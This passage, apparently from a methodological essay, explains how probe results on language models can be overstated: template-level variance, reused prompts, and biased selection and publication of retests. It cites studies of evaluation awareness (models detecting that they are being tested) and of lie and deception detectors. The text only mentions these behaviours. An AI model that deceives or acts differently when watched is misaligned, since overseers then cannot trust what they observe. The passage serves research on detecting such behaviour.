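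Psychologists call it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy when researchers treat the particular words or sentences in an experiment as the only ones of interest, then draw conclusions about language in general. Herbert Clark described it in 1973, as *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) recounts. The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much results vary between items as well as between conditions. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) makes the related point that one sampled answer may be a poor guide to how a model usually responds to a prompt. This matters for probes whose labels come from single sampled answers.

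Suppose a probe's true AUROC varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.10. A test on one template with 250 items per class has a sampling error of about 0.026, so the score looks precise. But its standard error as an estimate of the average over all templates is about 0.10, and adding more items from that template can't reduce it. Spreading the same 500 items over ten randomly chosen templates reduces the standard error to about 0.04.

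Reusing prompts across measurements can make one result look like several. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that two of its measurements used the same 195 prompts and a third used 134 of them. The paper therefore describes agreement among the three as confirmation on a shared set of prompts, not as replication.

### Which results get retested

Published retests would be a biased sample even if there were many more of them, because researchers choose what to retest. They may choose results they doubt, which would make probes seem less reliable than they are. They may also choose well-known results that others have built on, which probably makes probes seem more reliable than they are.

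Retests also require the original data. Noël could reanalyse only two studies of evaluation awareness, the ones with released score files, directions or prompts. In one, the correlation between evaluation awareness and model size across 15 models fell only from 0.60 to 0.56 after a correction for layer selection. In the other, the location of the peak layer was too uncertain to support the study's claim about it. Researchers who release their files may also be more careful than average, which would make their results more likely to survive a retest.

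Researchers probably publish failed retests less often than successful ones, especially when they test their own early result on more prompts and then drop the project. Suppose 60 of 100 small results would hold up on a larger set. If researchers publish 90% of the successful retests and 30% of the failures, readers will see 54 successes and 12 failures, an apparent survival rate of 82%. Sion published a failure, but it was a preregistered null result with two follow-ups, which is unusual.

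Small retests would also miss many real effects and make the survival rate look too low. A better way to estimate the rate would be to retest a random sample of published probes, each on a large set of prompts, using one criterion fixed in advance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) partly does this by testing eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes on the same new dataset, but eight is too few to estimate a rate well. If four of eight randomly chosen probes survived, the true survival rate could be from about 16% to 84%.
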